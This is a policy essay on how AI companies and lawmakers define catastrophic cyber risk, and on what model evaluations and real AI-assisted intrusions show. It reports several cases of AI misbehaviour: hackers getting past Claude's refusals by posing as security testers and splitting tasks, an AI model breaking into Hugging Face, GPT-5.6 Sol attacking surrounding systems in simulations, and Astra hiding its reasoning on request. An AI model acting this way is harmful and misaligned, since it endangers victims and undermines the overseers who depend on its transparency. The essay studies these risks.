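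The changes OpenAI announced concern monitoring, alignment and the security of its research computers, and they respond to the danger from the model itself. OpenAI did not say it would reconsider what a cyber catastrophe is or how much damage counts as severe.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated Astra Critical under the 2025 wording. That wording requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had paused part of Astra's training and continued smaller work under stricter controls, and then judged the safeguards sufficient for release. Whether this satisfied the rule depends on whether describing safeguards for one model counts as specifying a standard.

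The old levels were still in use two months later. Mehraj reported on 5 November, in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, that OpenAI had given another model the same rating under its framework. It does not appear to have published a replacement by then.

However, OpenAI had written a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, to comply with the law. The middle of its three cyber tiers nearly repeats High, but adds that the help would go to "small organizations". The top tier nearly repeats Critical, but replaces the sentence about catastrophe from unilateral actors with examples of what such a model would do, including running a long campaign and adapting to defences without human help.

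The document also uses a much lower threshold for harm, covering risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses in a single incident. OpenAI's own definition of severe harm, if read as 2,000 deaths or $200 billion, is 40 times higher for deaths and 200 times higher for financial losses. OpenAI acknowledges that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently.

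### What other companies count as a cyber danger

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, set formal thresholds for biological and chemical weapons in the 2024 and 2025 versions of its policy, but none for cyber. It listed "cyber operations" as an ability to investigate, and planned to ask specialists how far its models would help attackers and defenders. The 2026 versions, including the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, rely more on industry-wide recommendations, a safety plan and regular risk reports.

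Anthropic has restricted a model even without a formal threshold. In April 2026 it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release, mainly because of its hacking ability, and gave it to selected organisations that maintain important software. Without a formal threshold, however, outsiders have less to hold a company to.

One of Google DeepMind's first two cyber thresholds was closer to the cyber Pearl Harbor scenario than any of OpenAI's. In May 2024 it described a model that could enable an amateur to carry out severe attacks, such as those that disrupt critical national infrastructure. By September 2025 DeepMind had replaced both thresholds with a single one, for a model that gives enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". The new threshold doesn't mention amateurs or infrastructure. Expected harm depends on how likely an attack is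 as well as how bad it would be, so this wording at least lets an assessment take attackers' motives into account.

In February 2025, Meta based its cyber thresholds on three outcomes: automated break-ins at well-protected companies, automated discovery and exploitation of zero-days in popular software before defenders can patch them, and widespread losses from fraud and scams. Meta said it would not release a model that significantly helped with one of these outcomes, and would stop developing a model that uniquely enabled one. The list includes no blackout or industrial accident, and much of it describes ordinary crime on a larger scale.

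### What lawmakers count as a catastrophe

California's Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, is the legal text closest to describing a cyber Pearl Harbor. It covered mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, whether an AI model carried out the attack or gave someone precise instructions for it.

A year later he signed Senate Bill 53, which no longer requires an attack on infrastructure. Its threshold is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, from a single incident. (OpenAI's version of this threshold mentions only deaths.) But the bill counts a cyberattack only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". This part of the definition would cover a swarm of agents that blacked out a city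 unsupervised, but not a criminal gang that used a model to do the same thing and directed each step.

SB 53 therefore treats the model itself as the attacker, while most company thresholds concern people who misuse models. Lawmakers may have wanted to avoid making developers answer for everything their customers do. As a result, the law would cover a large enough accident like the Hugging Face break-in more clearly than it covers sabotage by a foreign state.

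New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also focuses on models that act without meaningful human intervention. The version legislators passed in June 2025 set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damages. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It lists "cyber offence" as one of four risks that developers of the largest models must assess. This category covers large, sophisticated attacks, including those on critical systems, whether AI makes them easier for more people to carry out or more damaging. Developers set their own risk levels, and the code specifies no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage for cyber risk. However, they must report a serious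 and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days.

| Rule | Trigger | Attacker assumed | Harm assumed | Numeric line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High (2025) | Removes bottlenecks to running more attacks | Existing kinds of attacker | Many more existing attacks | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars |
| OpenAI, Critical (2025) | Zero-days in many critical systems, or new attacks from a general goal | "Unilateral actors", or the model | Hacking of military, industrial or OpenAI systems | Same as High |
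| Anthropic (2024–25) | No formal cyber threshold | Not specified | Sophisticated destructive attacks | None for cyber |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Enough help with high-impact attacks | Not specified | Additional expected harm at severe scale | None |
| Meta (February 2025) | Significant help with a listed outcome, or uniquely enabling it | Mostly criminals, judging by the outcomes | Company break-ins, exploited zero-days, mass fraud | None |
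| EU code of practice (2025) | Levels that each developer sets | Malicious actors of any kind | Large, sophisticated attacks, including on critical systems | None for cyber |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Thresholds that each developer sets | The model, without meaningful oversight | Deaths, serious injuries or property loss | More than 50 people or $1 billion, in one incident |
| New York RAISE Act (as passed, June 2025) | Developer's own safety protocol | The model, without meaningful intervention | Deaths, serious injuries or financial damage | 100 people or $1 billion |

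Hackers have already done damage on the scale of the California and New York thresholds. NotPetya cost about $10 billion, ten times the laws' $1 billion threshold, though a court might not count all of its victims' lost business as lost property. If an unsupervised AI agent accidentally released something like NotPetya, the incident would probably meet both laws' financial tests, but not OpenAI's.

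GovAI's suggested threshold of $10 billion falls between $1 billion and $200 billion. A developer using it could compare its threat model with a real attack, but no past attack offers a comparison at $200 billion. At $1 billion, the developer would have to plan for a larger number of smaller incidents, which is closer to what criminals and careless tests have produced.

### What the company thresholds measure

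A company can test whether a model finds security flaws, but it cannot safely test whether the model's user would wreck a refinery or whether a country would recover afterwards. The table compares the companies' thresholds with the five premises of the cyber Pearl Harbor scenario.

| Threshold | Access | Physical damage | Scale | Motive | Paralysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Measured | Not needed | Partly measured | Taken for granted | Not needed |
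| OpenAI, Critical, through zero-days | Measured | Taken for granted | Partly measured | Taken for granted | Not claimed |
| OpenAI, Critical, through whole attacks | Measured | Depends on the target tested | Depends on the goal tested | Taken for granted | Not claimed |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Measured | Part of the estimate of harm | Part of the estimate of harm | Could be part of the estimate | Not claimed |
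| Meta, 2025 | Measured | Not needed | Partly measured | Taken for granted | Not needed |

One of the two routes to Critical is much harder than the other. A model that develops zero-days has shown only that it can break in. A model that could also black out a region when told simply to do so would have shown that it could navigate control systems, understand the equipment and coordinate the attack, the hardest part in GovAI's study of the grid. OpenAI joined the two routes with "or", so a model can be Critical without passing the harder test.

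OpenAI judged Astra this way. The evidence it described in September consisted of exploits for a well-protected browser and operating system. It mentioned no test on an industrial system, though such systems are central to the catastrophe in its explanation. The rating is good evidence that Astra can get into computers, but much weaker evidence of what it could do to a chemical plant.

A developer has reasons to assume that someone will want to carry out an attack. It only has to decide whether to restrict a model, and it cannot check what future attackers will want. Assuming the worst may lose it some business, but it avoids relying on a guess about motive. The assumption becomes a problem when people cite the threshold as evidence that an attack is likely, because the developer never assessed that.

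State laws leave this measurement to developers. SB 53 sets a $1 billion loss threshold and requires each large developer to decide which abilities could cause a loss that large. The threshold has no effect on a model until the developer links a test score to such a loss, and the law does not specify how to do that.

### Did AI companies inherit the cyber Pearl Harbor scenario?

Lawson's charge that AI companies are repeating an old script is well documented for their "day after" exercises. Calling the thresholds "inherited" could mean that they draw on the earlier warnings, describe the same event, or make the same assumptions.

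The documents draw mostly on one another, as their citations show. The beta version of OpenAI's framework refers to the White House commitments and credits other organisations for publishing Responsible Scaling Policies, the type of policy that Anthropic adopted in September 2023. The 2025 version credits Anthropic's policy for OpenAI's reporting procedure and Meta's framework for part of OpenAI's method of choosing risks. Neither version cites Panetta, the reports of the 1990s or any scholar of cyberwar.

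The ideas then passed into law. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. The AI Act's wording suggests that the ideas reached Europe less directly. The White House commitments' phrase "vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use" reappears almost word for word in the Act's introduction. The code of practice expanded it, and OpenAI copied the expanded version into its 2026 governance document. OpenAI had helped to make the White House commitments in 2023, so the rule it was complying with came partly from its own promise.

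AI lawmakers inherited some of their vocabulary from the 1990s, the period of the early cyber Pearl Harbor warnings. In July 1996, the month after Deutch warned of an electronic Pearl Harbor, President Clinton signed an order on infrastructure so vital that its loss would have a "debilitating impact" on defence or the economy. Congress put similar words into the Patriot Act in 2001. Biden's order on AI used the Patriot Act's definition of critical infrastructure, and SB 1047 used nearly the same language. This doesn't show that AI lawmakers also inherited the prediction of a cyber Pearl Harbor, because people who dismiss that prediction use the term "critical infrastructure" too.

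People could also have brought the idea into the companies. Paul Nakasone, a former head of US Cyber Command, joined OpenAI's board in June 2024 and sits on the committee that oversees its safety decisions. But OpenAI had written about catastrophe from unilateral actors six months before he joined. It may have had other advisers with a similar background, though nothing published connects them to what it wrote.

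OpenAI's sentence seems more likely to draw on research into threats to humanity's survival, a field that has long worried about technologies that let one person do enormous damage. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a world in which anybody could build a nuclear bomb from ordinary materials. He and two colleagues had earlier described the "unilateralist's curse", the danger that when many people can each take a harmful step alone, the least cautious will take it. The phrase "unilateral actors" is much closer to this literature than to Panetta, who spoke of nations and extremist groups. Shevlane's paper on extreme risks, which two OpenAI employees co-wrote, also used the figure of hundreds of billions of dollars seven months before the beta did. These resemblances are suggestive, but OpenAI has not said who wrote the sentence or what they had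 read.

The evidence for a shared scenario is weaker than Lawson's comparison implies. The High threshold and Meta's list both describe an increase in the kinds of attacks that already happen. The Critical threshold covers the same targets as a cyber Pearl Harbor, but it doesn't include a named enemy, a coordinated strike or a paralysed country. SB 1047 and DeepMind's 2024 threshold were closer to that scenario, but neither is in force. If AI developers and lawmakers did adopt the scenario, they have since been removing parts of it.

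The AI threshold documents share the central assumption of the "Cyber Pearl Harbor" warnings, as their wording shows. Like Panetta, OpenAI goes straight from the break-in to the catastrophe. Both leave out the work of turning access into lasting physical harm at many sites while people are trying to repair the damage. The difficulty of that work stopped the Triton hackers and limited the damage in Poland.

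That doesn't prove OpenAI learned the assumption from American officials. People who know computers better than power stations could easily make the same assumption independently, as L0pht's hackers may have done in 1998. Wherever the assumption came from, OpenAI could close the gap by publishing the steps by which a unilateral actor would get from a zero-day to thousands of deaths, and testing its models on the steps after the break-in.

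## What AI adds: tests of cyber capability and attacks that used it

The companies' thresholds mostly measure how well a model breaks into computers, not how much of the rest of an attack it can do. Testers have started to study the rest by letting models attack imitation networks, and security firms have caught hackers using AI against real ones. There is plenty of evidence about access, the first premise of the cyber Pearl Harbor scenario, but little about the later premises.

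### Attacks on a simulated office network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built a simulated company network to test models on whole attacks instead of single skills. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and must complete 32 steps, from exploring it to taking it over. AISI first estimated that a human expert would need 14 hours, and later raised the estimate to 20.

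For *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. On the same computing budget, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for OpenAI's GPT-4o to 9.8 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. With ten times the budget, Opus 4.6 averaged about 16. The operator needed no extra skill to get that improvement, only a little more money. *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities*, an online summary of the tests, puts the cost at about £65 per attempt.

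Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release, became the first model to finish the attack when AISI tested it in April 2026. A month later AISI tested a newer version and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The results come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* and *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The table also includes results from a second range, which simulates an industrial control system.

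| Model | Average steps out of 32 | Office attacks completed | Industrial attacks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, a tenth of the budget | 1.7 | None | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 16 | None | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 | None |
| GPT-5.5, May 2026 | Not stated | 3 of 10 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May 2026 | Not stated | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

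Long attacks magnify small differences in reliability at each step. If every step were equally hard and independent of the others, a model that completed a 32-step attack in three of ten attempts would succeed at each step about 96% of the time, and one that completed it in six of ten would succeed about 98% of the time.

The network had no security staff or monitoring software, and AISI did not penalise a model for actions that would have set off alarms. By the same arithmetic, if defenders had a 5% chance of noticing the intruder at each step, the chance of getting through all 32 steps unnoticed would be about 19%, and the best model's success rate would fall from 60% to roughly 12%. An attacker who can make hundreds of attempts on different companies might accept those odds, but one who needs to get into a particular company might not.

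AISI therefore claimed only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone had given it access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems, and it plans tests that include active defenders.

AISI also measures progress by the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, where length is how long the task takes a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which would mean a sixfold increase in a year instead of a threefold one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. AISI could not tell by how much, because its longest task takes an expert 12 hours and the two models rarely failed even the long ones. Only six of its tasks take eight hours or more, so although models are clearly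 completing longer tasks, the recent estimates of how fast that length is growing rest on little data.

### The evidence for Astra's Critical rating

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. The strongest evidence came from tests in which OpenAI's own experts monitored the model for safety but gave it no ideas or directions.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which Astra received the source code of a widely used browser, common research tools and an instruction to find unknown flaws and use them to break in. It could split the work among up to 64 subordinate agents. After 29 hours it had a working attack, but experts then found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the released product. OpenAI asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another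 12 hours. In a second test, Astra went from an ordinary user's account to full control of a well-protected operating system in less than 12 hours.

Astra's scores on standard tests are less informative. It scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks models to turn 41 published flaws in a browser component into working attacks, but OpenAI warned that Astra may have learned about some of them in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given but succeeded with a different published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI then built a similar test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and found and used two zero-days in the process.

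Irregular, a security company that OpenAI brought in, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra found serious zero-days in browsers, phones and a widely used cloud database. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

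This complicates the rating, because the Critical threshold concerns "hardened" systems. Irregular's hardest targets may have been tougher than the browser and operating system OpenAI chose, or Astra may have had less time on them. Either way, "hardened" covers a wide range of protection, and a model can be Critical by OpenAI's standard and still fail to break into the best-protected systems.

OpenAI lists three catastrophes that it wants Astra's safeguards to prevent: a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of industrial control systems or other critical infrastructure, and a multibillion-dollar break-in to the international financial system. Its tests bear most directly on the first. The system card describes no test on a plant's control equipment, so the best evidence on sabotage comes from other sources.

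### Simulated water and power plants

AISI's industrial range has only seven steps, but it was the harder of the two for early models. The most recent models in AISI's first study averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and none got further than three. Mythos Preview also failed in April, but it got stuck in the office-network part of the range, so the failure revealed little about its skill with control systems. About a month later, the newer version completed the range in three of ten attempts.

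That is the best public evidence that a model can attack a control system by itself, but it was one short attack on one simulated system with nobody defending it. In Ukraine and Poland, hackers reached real controls, and staff restored service within hours by hand or from backups.

In October 2026 the security company Frenos published a much larger study, with 16,980 tests of ten models. In 13,884 of the tests, a model had to make a single decision. Another 576 were simulated runs. The headlines came from the remaining 2,520, in which a model had to write a complete plan for attacking an industrial system, such as the software that monitors water treatment. According to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*, the three best models produced workable plans between 89.5% and 92.9% of the time.

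The other models did far worse. Sabin (2026) reported in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* that three more models Frenos counted as frontier succeeded in 17.9% to 31.9% of attempts. The best foreign open-weight model, which anybody can download and run, succeeded in 36.2%, and the best American open-weight model in 5.2%. Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders cannot tell whether the weak ones lacked the ability or refused to help. That would matter a great deal to somebody choosing a model for an attack.

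A workable plan is also far from enough to cause a blackout. The researchers gave the models information about the targets that real attackers have had to spend months collecting. Some plans left out essential steps or assumed access that the attacker did not have. Comparable mistakes have caused parts of real attacks to fail, as in Kyiv in 2016 and Poland in 2025. Frenos said its study did not show that AI could choose a target or carry out an attack without human direction.

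The study may also understate what models can do. Harry Thomas, the company's co-founder, said that the researchers had guided the models with fairly simple software and that better software would probably have raised the scores. Even a poorly planned attack can cause trouble, because unexpected traffic can disrupt old industrial equipment and could, for example, stop a pump by accident.

Two smaller experiments suggest the same. Cybersecurity Dive reported that researchers at the security firm Forescout had used Claude to adapt an attack on a known flaw in one industrial controller to work on another device. They concluded that AI lowers the barrier for attackers, but that significant obstacles remain without a human guiding it. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes how researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory,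 used Claude to imitate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant. They did this much faster than before, and wanted to find the plant's weaknesses before an attacker did.

### Hackers who used AI

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed what it said was the first large espionage campaign in which AI did most of the work. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The hackers got into a few of them. They told Claude they worked for a security firm doing authorised tests, and split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless.

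Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, with people making a handful of important decisions. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as a secret discovery, so the hackers had to check its output. Outside researchers complained that Anthropic had not published the technical traces needed to verify its account. If the account is right, it is strong evidence that AI reduces the labour espionage requires. The hackers copied data, and nobody reported that they had tried to damage anything.

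A later case came closer to infrastructure. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to break into several Mexican government bodies and steal large amounts of data. One victim was the water and drainage utility for the Monterrey area. Researchers at Gambit Security recovered the attacker's files and asked Dragos, an industrial security firm, to help investigate the breach at the utility.

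Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reconstructs the attack from more than 350 of these files, most of them malicious scripts written by AI. Claude planned the intrusion and built the tools, while the GPT models processed the stolen data. Claude wrote a 17,000-line program and kept improving it during the attack. Claude took two days to turn a simple program for controlling hijacked machines into one of professional quality, which Dragos thought would normally take days or weeks.

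The attacker had shown no interest in industrial equipment. But while exploring the utility's office network, Claude found a server that linked the network to the control systems, identified it and rated it a valuable target. It then read the manufacturer's documentation, drew up a list of likely passwords and tried them all. None worked, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker ever reached the control systems.

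With knowledge supplied by the model, an attacker who knew nothing about control systems got far enough that only a password blocked access to them. But the password was not a factory default, and that was enough to stop the model. Dragos found no new industrial techniques in the files and wrote that some of the public discussion of AI attacks on infrastructure had amplified fear and hype. It sells monitoring for industrial networks, so it had little commercial reason to understate the danger.

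Other sources describe a more immediate threat. MindStudio's *NSA Warning*, a software company's blog post, reports that five American agencies, including the NSA and the FBI, warned of an active threat from hackers using AI to write attack scripts aimed at energy and water equipment. The scripts drew on existing open-source code, and the warning concerned controllers that owners had left reachable from the internet. Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026) cites a similar warning along with the *Telegraph*'s report that Iran-backed hackers shut down the British power plant, and puts the shutdown at four days. The shutdown is evidence about AI only if someone shows that the hackers used it.

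Anthropic has compared the misuse it detects with ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' methods, and all 13,873 of its observations fitted existing categories. That supports Dragos's view that attackers are using AI to do familiar things. But Anthropic pointed out that the most dangerous users differ from the rest by letting the model run the whole attack and change course by itself, and the catalogue has no entry for that.

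Charl van der Walt, head of research at Orange Cyberdefense, said that not all of the roughly 7,500 extortion attacks the company counted in the first nine months of 2026 had involved AI, according to Adevărul. He also said that none of the attacks his team had analysed was a fully automated attack run by AI, but he did not say how many it had analysed.

An earlier count from Orange Cyberdefense found 4,685 victims in the first nine months of 2025 and about 7,100 in the whole year. If the two counts are comparable, there were about 2,400 victims in the last three months of 2025, compared with about 2,500 in each quarter of 2026. The jump would then have come before Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 or Astra existed, with little growth since. Late additions to the 2025 count could explain part of the jump.

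These numbers come from the websites where gangs name their victims to pressure them, so they don't cover espionage or sabotage. Marcus Hutchins, a researcher who helped stop WannaCry in 2017, told the *Financial Times* that criminals won't spend money on zero-days while they can get in free by tricking people out of their passwords. He thought China, Russia and the United States were different, because they build tools for later use and outsiders see only the ones they have used. The Frontier Model Forum, which concedes that cyber risks are easy to overstate, says that hackers linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea have all used advanced AI agents.

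### The offence–defence balance

Even with the same AI model, attackers may gain more than defenders because they can act faster on the flaws it finds. An attacker can use a flaw as soon as a working exploit exists. A defender has to wait for the software maker to write a patch and for every owner to test and install it, and AI speeds up only some of those steps.

The best recent argument that AI favors attackers is that a patch can show them how to attack. Anyone can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw that was fixed, then attack machines that haven't been updated. This used to take skill and time. ExploitBench gives the model the patch and a description of the flaw, much as an attacker would have them after a public release, and Astra's perfect score suggests that the skill is no longer scarce. Keeping the source code secret may not help much either. In another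 test, OpenAI gave Astra 262 programs without their source code and four tries at each. Astra solved 99.2% of them, compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Bridgewater's analysts had found that the average time between the disclosure of a flaw and its first use fell from a month to 11 days. If every attacker took exactly that long, an office that installs patches after 20 days would once have been safe but would now be exposed for nine days. A plant that can install them only at its next planned shutdown, 180 days away, would be exposed for 169 days instead of 150, an increase of 13%. Faster exploits therefore increase the risk most for organisations that were patching reasonably well. Plants were already exposed for most of the year, and some of their equipment will never get a patch. The bigger change for them is that more people can now use their long-standing flaws.

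Defenders, however, can prepare the network that an intruder has to work in, which the summary *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities* calls their ability to "shape the battlefield". They can divide the network into separate parts, set traps and watch for strange behaviour. Decoy files stopped the wiper at the large Polish heat plant, and they would have worked just as well if AI had written the wiper.

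Irregular's results offer some support for this. In its tests of single skills, Astra succeeded every time at finding and exploiting flaws and at simulated network attacks, but only 52% of the time at avoiding detection. Monitoring will hold up better than patching if that gap persists, which it may not. Paul Shaver of the security firm Armadin told Sabin that AI agents can already explore a network and analyse large amounts of data without necessarily setting off alarms.

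Defenders also have better access to the strongest models, at least for a while. OpenAI limits Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to vetted testers, and reported that the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set designed to trick it into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who tried ten such tricks, each with an independent 8.5% chance of working, would still have about a 59% chance of getting past the refusals at least once, so OpenAI has further layers of monitoring. European defenders are buying similar tools. CNA's *Orange unit signs deal to Mistral's latest AI cybersecurity model* reports that in October 2026 Orange Cyberdefense agreed to use a cybersecurity model from the French company Mistral to test its clients' defences.

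Finding flaws faster can also hurt defenders, because anyone who has to install more patches in less time will test each one less. Adevărul reports that American officials linked hurried software updates to a failure on an internal NSA network and to the November outages at Microsoft and in air traffic control. The published causes of the November outages do not support that link.

Attackers probably have the advantage for now, as Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre argued in September. Their advantage is largest against old equipment that its owners cannot update or monitor, which includes a lot of infrastructure. It is smallest against products such as browsers, whose makers can find flaws with the same AI models and send fixes to most users within days.

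### How far AI changes the five premises

AI has clearly made it easier to gain access to systems. Attackers need less skill and hours instead of weeks, and a model can try many targets at once. But access was already the best supported of the five premises, and hackers who found default passwords got in without Astra. In the earlier illustration, each premise had an 80% chance of being true, which gave the whole scenario a 33% chance. Making access certain raises that only to 41%. To change the odds much, AI would have to make the other premises more likely too.

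The evidence is weakest on physical damage. Models can read equipment manuals, and in Mexico one supplied industrial knowledge that the attacker lacked, but manuals do not contain a plant's own drawings and settings. Robert Lee of Dragos thinks AI may help with these too. The hackers who attacked Ukraine's grid have collected data on such systems for years, and he expects them to use models to turn that knowledge into larger attacks. He thinks it is safe to predict that people will die from attacks on industrial equipment.

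He may be right, but no published case shows AI helping anyone to break a machine. Neither AISI nor Frenos has reported a test in which a model had to defeat independent safety equipment while operators tried to stop it. A national laboratory could run one on spare equipment, like the generator that Idaho's engineers used in their 2007 test. The result would be better evidence about the risk of catastrophe than another perfect score on a test of browser flaws.

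In theory, AI could matter most for scale, because copies of a model can share the work of attacking many targets together. GovAI identified scale as the main obstacle to a catastrophic grid attack. If a team needed six months to study each of 100 utilities, it would need 50 years to study them all. If AI cut each study to two weeks, the team would need about four years.

But a larger attack also gives defenders more chances to discover it. If each of the 100 utilities had a 2% chance of noticing the intruder during the preparations, there would be about an 87% chance that at least one would notice, and a single warning could alert the rest. AI could reduce the attacker's risk of discovery by shortening the preparations, or increase it by producing more activity that defenders could detect.

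Researchers have hardly begun to test any of this. Kellerer and Hagenmeyer (*GridStratLLM*, 2026) used language models to plan attacks on a smart grid and produced a dataset covering about 24 hours, with 436 attacks, 212 of them coordinated. This is a useful start, but coordinating attacks in a research dataset is much easier than coordinating them across companies with different equipment and staff. The French refrigeration attack avoided this problem by hitting the same few kinds of controller everywhere.

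AI gives governments no new reason to attack, but it may change who attacks and what they attack. The Mexican intruder was after data but ended up trying to enter a water utility's control systems because a model had identified those systems. Attackers who had no plan to attack infrastructure might do so because AI has made it easy.

The attacker may be an AI model rather than a person, as in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later ran its models without its usual safeguards in a simulation that gave them a similar opportunity. GPT-5.6 Sol targeted the surrounding systems in 56% of tests, and Astra in none. Good behaviour is weaker evidence in a simulation than outside one, especially since the company reports that Astra is better than its predecessor at hiding its reasoning when told to.

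Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks the worst reasonable scenario is an accident. He imagines an attack that uses some AI, gets out of control and spreads through vulnerable systems around the world, like a much stronger WannaCry or NotPetya. Ambulances would be turned away, schools could not pay their bills and shops could not take payments. AI could plausibly make things much worse in this way even if nobody chose to paralyse a country.

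It would also fall short of paralysis unless the disruption lasted for weeks. AI might help attackers strike again while engineers were repairing the damage, or help the engineers find and fix the fault sooner. The tests so far end when the model gets into the network, takes it over or finishes its plan, so they don't measure how long recovery would take.

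## Cyberattack and bioterrorism compared

Developers probably list cyberattacks beside biological weapons because a lack of skill holds attackers back in both fields, and a language model can supply skill. A nuclear bomb needs uranium or plutonium, which governments guard closely. Hacking needs only a computer, and many ordinary laboratories have equipment that can grow dangerous bacteria. OpenAI closely tracks biological, chemical and cyber abilities, but keeps nuclear and radiological weapons on a secondary list of dangers that need more research.

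Hackers attack companies every day but have rarely killed anyone. Terrorists have hardly ever used biological weapons, but natural diseases have killed hundreds of millions of people.

### The record of bioterrorism

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with money and trained scientists, made the most determined attempt by any private group to make biological weapons. *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat* (Leitenberg, 2005) reports that the cult tried from 1990 to 1994 to produce and spread anthrax bacteria and botulinum toxin, and failed. In 1993 members sprayed anthrax from the roof of a Tokyo building, but they had a harmless strain used in vaccines. The cult succeeded only with a chemical weapon, the nerve gas sarin, which killed 13 people and injured thousands when it was released on the Tokyo subway in March 1995.

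Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, led a project to find out why the cult failed with biological weapons. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published the project's report, *Aum Shinrikyo*, in 2011. Danzig's team interviewed important members of the cult, some of them on death row, according to NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. He concluded that a trained chemist can follow a recipe, but growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011).

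Al-Qaida made less progress. It recruited people with doctorates, collected scientific papers and planned a laboratory near Kandahar, Afghanistan. One of its contacts could find only a harmless anthrax culture, and the group does not seem to have begun laboratory work before American forces arrived in late 2001. Followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh did grow a pathogen. In 1984 they put salmonella in restaurant salad bars in Oregon to keep voters away from a local election, which made 751 people ill but killed no one.

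The attack that worked best came in autumn 2001, when somebody posted letters containing finely powdered anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. Leitenberg, writing before investigators had named anyone, pointed out that the letters would provide little evidence about terrorists if the sender worked in America's own biodefence programme. In 2008 the FBI named Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, who had killed himself before prosecutors could charge him. A National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove the case.

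Tin, Sabeti and Ciottone (2022), in *Bioterrorism*, counted 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents between 1970 and 2019, about one in every 5,000 terrorist attacks. These attacks killed nine people and injured 806. They attributed most of the 33 to a single American suspect. A broader count, *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons*, found 123 events involving biological agents between 1990 and 2020. Such totals depend heavily on what researchers include. Leitenberg complained that some analysts had counted hoaxes, which ran into the tens of thousands after the 2001 anthrax letters.

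By comparison, Orange Cyberdefense counted about 7,100 cases of cyber extortion in 2025, or 19 a day. According to estimates for American hospitals, ransomware killed more Medicare patients between 2016 and 2021 than bioterrorists killed worldwide in fifty years.

### Why many small attacks do not predict a large one

Ordinary losses from cyberattacks are fairly easy to estimate because attacks are frequent. If extortion cases arrive independently, chance alone would change a yearly total of 7,100 by only about 1%, so an insurer can treat most of the change from year to year as a real trend. The rate of fatal bioterrorism is much harder to estimate because attacks are so rare. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) cites a review of 42 incidents between 1972 and 2014, of which only the 2001 anthrax letters killed anyone. One fatal attack in 43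 years is consistent with a true rate anywhere from one every eight years to one every 1,700 years.

The cyber record is no better than the bioterrorism record for estimating the chance of a catastrophe. A standard calculation finds the highest yearly chance at which a run of years without a catastrophe would still be at least 5% likely. By this method, 35 years without a cyber Pearl Harbor rule out a yearly chance above roughly 8%, and 50 years without a catastrophic bioterrorist attack rule out one above roughly 6%. The thousands of extortion cases don't lower the 8% limit, because locking a company's files is not a smaller version of blacking out a country.

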